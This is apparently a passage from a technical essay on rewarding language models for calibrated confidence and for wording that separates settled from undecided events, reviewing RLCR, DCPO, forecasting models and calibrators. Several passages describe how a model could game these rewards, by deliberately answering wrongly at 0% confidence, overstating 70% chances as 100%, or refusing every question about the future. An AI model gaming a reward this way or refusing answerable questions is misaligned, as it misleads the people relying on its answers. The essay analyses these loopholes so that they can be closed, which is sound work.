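This reward has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. It could name a country that has never qualified for a World Cup, give it a 0% chance of winning, and collect the full reward of 1. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding the old reward for correctness. With *y* = 1 for a right answer, their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), uses

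*R* = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

Under this reward, a model that honestly states its chance *t* of being right earns *t* − *t*(1 − *t*) = *t*² on average. This average grows with *t*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model states that chance, compared with 0 for a deliberate mistake.

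The logarithmic score is also proper, but it would not work here. An honest guess at 20% confidence would score 0.2 minus a penalty of about 0.5, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence. Answering wrongly on purpose would score higher whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right, and for most questions about tournament winners the chance is well below that.

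Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of how it might be wrong, and finally its confidence as a number. They used 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed.

RLCR cut the expected calibration error on these questions to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with correctness alone). On six other sets of questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high. For some of these unfamiliar questions, the model still gave contradictory answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%.

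The reward mattered more than the written analysis. The model trained only for correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 when the researchers asked it to analyse its uncertainty, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09. Prompting a model to analyse its uncertainty is therefore a poor substitute for training.

None of these questions was about the future, and every answer was already fixed. Damani and colleagues note that their set-up does not distinguish epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. RLCR rewards a correct confidence of 60% in the same way whether the doubt comes from a missing paragraph or from a match still to be played.

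### Separate rewards, and a problem with open events

Ma and colleagues argue that combining rewards for correctness and calibration makes the two goals interfere. If a model is overconfident, the calibration term makes confident text less likely. But confident answers are also more often right, so this can make right answers less likely too. Their alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model write its answer, then a dividing marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward changes only how the model writes what comes before the marker, and the confidence reward changes only what comes after it.

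The confidence reward compares the model's confidence score with a target based on whether this answer was right and what fraction of the model's eight attempts at the problem were right. If six of the eight are right and the two parts count equally, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The table gives averages over five maths tests for versions of Qwen3-8B that output a confidence score.

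| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correct answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Whether RLCR lowers accuracy depends on the comparison. The model trained for correct answers scored 60.4% when it did not have to state a confidence, well ahead of RLCR, but only 57.4% when it did. On the 2024 AIME, a hard competition, the loss was larger, from 40.0% to 32.8%. Damani and colleagues found no real loss on their own, easier maths tests.

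DCPO would be risky for open events. Its reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected difference from the outcome is 0.42 if the stated confidence is 70% and 0.30 if it is 100%. Averaging over attempts protects against this in maths, where a model may solve the same problem six times out of eight. But if all eight forecasts of a match name Spain, they are all right or all wrong. The average is then 1 or 0, and a model would maximise its expected reward by stating 100% for every 70% favourite.

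A squared reward can fail on open events too, because of a step in GRPO, the training method behind both systems. GRPO compares several attempts at a question and makes the better ones more likely. When a model says 70% for events with a 70% chance, the seven in ten that happen should each push its estimate up a little, and the three that don't should each push it down more, so that the pushes cancel. But GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread, which makes all the pushes about the same size. The seven then outweigh the three, and the stated probability climbs towards 100%. Bereket and Leskovec, whom Ma and colleagues cite, reported this overconfidence about chance outcomes in 2025. Leaving out the division avoids it, though a developer working on maths problems might never notice the difference.

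### Training on yesterday's news

Developers can use news articles to train models on events whose outcomes were open. A program writes a question that an article answers, then gives the question to a model whose training data end before the article appeared. Because the outcome is already known, developers can reward the model's answer immediately.

News also provides questions that leave even very capable models unsure, such as the outcome of the next election. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, observe that such material gets harder to find as models master existing question sets, and that a method that learns only from confident right answers will overestimate confidence elsewhere.

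*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared two models trained this way. OpenForecaster-8B, from the OpenForesight project, started as Qwen3-8B. Its developers trained it on about 52,000 open-ended questions generated from news articles, along with yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and rewarded both accuracy and the Brier score. Future-as-a-Label started as the larger Qwen3-32B and was trained on 5,120 yes-or-no questions with the logarithmic score as its reward. The logarithmic score is safe for yes-or-no questions because the model states only the probability of "yes" and gives no separate answer that it could deliberately get wrong.

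Dai and colleagues tested both on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Brier, main test | Calibration error, main test | Brier, Kalshi | Calibration error, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
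| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Future-as-a-Label 32B | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |

Both trained models did clearly better on the main test than the models they started from. But on Kalshi, Future-as-a-Label did worse than its starting model, and worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Calibration learned from one source of questions may not carry over to another. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under such shifts among the field's open problems.

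Most of the gain on the main test was in calibration. AUROC, which measures how well forecasts rank events that happened above those that didn't, rose only from 0.633 to 0.663 for the smaller model and from 0.661 to 0.677 for the larger. The models mainly learned to make less extreme forecasts, and improved much less at telling near-certain events from toss-ups.

### Correcting the forecast instead of the model

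Developers can also correct a model's forecasts without changing the model. Simple calibrators, like the log-odds adjustment described earlier, apply a fixed formula, so they adjust identical forecasts in the same way. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to use the question as well as the forecast, so it can raise one 80% forecast and lower another.

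The calibrator outputs a spread of possible chances for the event, built from Beta distributions. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its mean, α/(α + β), serves as the corrected forecast. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 percentage points. A single yes-or-no outcome can't distinguish them, since both give the event a 60% chance. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts for the event.

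The correction lowered the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.125 and their calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.742, so the correction also slightly improved the ordering of the forecasts, which no single increasing formula can do. It also helped on Kalshi, where the simple formulas made calibration worse.

Dai and colleagues call the width of the spread epistemic uncertainty, and it predicted the size of the forecasting errors. A wide spread could warn readers that a forecast is weakly grounded. But for Polymarket questions, the human data are prices recorded over time. If a price moves from 50% to 97% as news arrives, the spread is wide even if traders agreed at every moment. A narrow spread does not show that an event is settled either, since everyone can agree that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads both before the toss and after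 it, while the result is still hidden.

*CHAIN* works while the model makes its forecast, without changing the model. It sorts the evidence into chains of causes that lead to the event or away from it, and gives more weight to recent facts and direct causes. It then removes chains that largely repeat one another. If two independent chains each support an event with strength 0.5, their combined strength is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but two reports of the same fact should still count as 0.5. Finally, it blends the result with the model's own forecast, relying more on the evidence when there is plenty.

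With GPT-4o mini, average calibration error on four sets of questions fell from 0.197 to 0.102, and accuracy rose from 59% to 72%. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per set, so some of the smaller gains amount to one or two questions. Removing repeated evidence could also help with wording, since ten articles that copy one rumour can make the rumoured event sound scheduled.

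### From numbers to words

A well-calibrated 60% is more useful to a reader than an overconfident 90%. Most answers contain no probabilities, though, and a model could learn to give calibrated ones and still write "will" in every sentence.

One remedy is to reward a model for what its words lead a reader to believe. Damani and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Stengel-Eskin and others, in which a "speaker" model's reward depends on how confident a "listener" judges it to be. Neil Band and colleagues extended the idea in 2024. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. They first taught Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence in long answers. A simulated reader then used those answers to give probabilities for related questions, and the model received a higher reward when those probabilities were better. The training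 did not limit the model to a fixed list of hedges.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for a model to signal uncertainty on factual questions. In the first, the model stated its confidence *p* and scored 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to the RLCR reward. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, with accuracy almost unchanged. In the second, the model inserted a written marker in its reasoning when it was unsure of a fact. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it.

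With these numbers, an answer with a chance *t* of being right has an expected score of 5*t* − 2(1 − *t*) = 7*t* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*t* with it. Using the marker gives the higher expected score when *t* is below 4/7, or about 57%. The marker can therefore warn readers that an answer is doubtful, but it can't help them distinguish a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance. After training, 59% of the wrong answers contained the marker, up from 38%. This is useful for deciding when to search the web, which was one of the marker's purposes.

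Guo and colleagues also call a wrong answer an "epistemic" error if the model's confidence was above 50%, and an "aleatoric" error otherwise. By that definition, a hesitant wrong answer about someone's birthplace is an aleatoric error, even though a birthplace is a settled fact. A developer who used these labels to train wording would teach the model to signal how confident it is instead of whether the matter is settled.

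### Explaining why a question has no answer

In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse unanswerable questions and explain why. They began with five hand-written pairs of questions for each of four kinds of unanswerable question, including one they call "futuristic". Each pair matched an answerable question with a similar unanswerable one. The method then had four steps.

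1. The model rewrote more than 5,000 ordinary questions as unanswerable ones, using the pairs as examples.
2. It wrote a response to each new question, with an instruction that said what kind of question it was.
3. It scored how far each new question and response differed from the original, and the researchers kept only those above a threshold.
4. The researchers trained the model on what remained and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

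The models tested were Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, which are now far behind current models. After training, Llama 2's F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions about the future rose from 0.36 to 0.70 on one test set and from 0.22 to 0.95 on another. GPT-4 rated the trained models' responses to such questions above the original models' in 58% to 66% of comparisons.

When a model gives a reason for refusing to answer, it can show whether the matter is still undecided or the model just doesn't know the outcome. "Nobody has chosen the host yet" and "The committee has chosen, but I don't know whom" are both refusals, but only the second gives the reader a reason to look up the answer. Deng and colleagues didn't train for this distinction, however. Their answerable questions came from ordinary collections of factual questions, so here too a model could succeed by refusing every question about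 the future.

### What developers ask for

In their guidelines, developers also ask models to express confidence honestly. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in 2024, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Guo and colleagues' four rewards follow the same order. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty where it matters and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

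The ranking works poorly for events that are still undecided. If Spain win in 2030, "Spain will win" will rank as the best possible answer because it was confident and right, even though nobody had grounds to say it in 2026. Anthropic's rule avoids this problem because its test of an answer is the model's confidence at the time. But a model could follow either rule and still use the same words for an undecided match and for a finished match whose score it lacks.

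### Two coins, one reward

Rewards based on outcomes can teach models part of the distinction. Astronomers' eclipse predictions come true and World Cup favourites usually don't win, so a Brier reward encourages a model to give a predicted eclipse a probability close to 100% and a win by the favourite perhaps 15%. If the model's wording reflects these probabilities, it will also describe the two events differently.

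Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts gives it no reason to word settled and contingent claims differently when their probabilities are the same. A 50% forecast of heads earns a Brier reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 both for a coin that has been tossed and covered and for one still to be tossed, whichever way either lands. More data or a better scoring rule would not change this. Neither would rewarding the forecast that a simulated reader derives from the text, because the reader would arrive at 50% for both coins.

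Rewarding a model for the reader's *decision* might close this gap. Suppose a reader earns 1 point for calling a coin correctly and can give up 0.1 points to look at it first. If the coin has landed but is covered, looking raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9. If it hasn't been tossed, looking reveals nothing about the result and lowers the expected score to 0.4. A model rewarded for the reader's score would therefore gain by making clear whether the coin has landed. In realistic tasks, "looking" could mean searching for a result, phoning a court or waiting for a vote. Nobody appears to have trained a model this way.

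### Training data that could teach the difference

A more direct method is to write examples of good wording. The examples should come in groups that share a subject and a tense but differ in what has already happened. In the table, the user asks on Thursday about something that will happen or become public on Friday.

| Situation | Suitable wording | Wording to reject |
|---|---|---|
| A jury voted on Wednesday and the court will read out the verdict on Friday | "The jury has decided, but the verdict isn't public" | "The jury could still go either way" |
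| The jury will vote on Friday morning | "The jury hasn't decided yet" | "The verdict is already fixed" |
| The court has listed a hearing for Friday | "The hearing is scheduled for Friday" | "Nobody can know when the hearing will be" |
| High tide is due at noon on Friday | "High tide will be at noon" | "High tide may be at noon" |

The last two rows are as important as the first two because, without settled and scheduled events, the model would be safest doubting every sentence about the future. The set also needs false claims, such as a tide table for the wrong harbour.

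Results that the model hasn't learned are harder to supply. Unanswerable questions are a poor substitute because, as Hager and colleagues point out, they produce aleatoric uncertainty, whereas a gap in knowledge is epistemic. The researchers instead removed easy science facts from a copy of a model, or disrupted its processing at random, and trained a probe on the copy's uncertainty. Developers could use the first method to generate examples of questions whose answers the model lacks. Recent news would be simpler, because the result of a match played after the model's cutoff is already missing and the model doesn't have to be altered.

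The main risk is that a model learns a stock phrase. It might write "nobody can know yet" whenever a question contains "will", or "already decided" whenever a question mentions an envelope. The risk is smaller if the training examples include several acceptable wordings for each situation and some envelopes that are still empty. Testing on subjects missing from the training set would reveal some of the remaining shortcuts. A follow-up question would reveal more, because a model that has learned only the phrase will not take into account that yesterday's leak from the jury room matters in the first row of the table and may be out of date in the second.

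Training on even a small set of written examples can make a model worse at other tasks. When Damani and colleagues began their maths training with 500 sample analyses of uncertainty, the model became better calibrated, but it answered only 43.8% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 50.9% without the samples, possibly because it had forgotten other skills. Developers would have to check general ability as well as wording.

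If a developer teaches a model these distinctions before training it on human preferences, the preference training could undo some of that learning. A reward model like the one Zhou and colleagues tested would penalise "the jury hasn't decided yet" if it treated the phrase as an ordinary hedge. To prevent this, raters would need to know what had already happened in each case and mark down a flat "will" that the facts didn't support.
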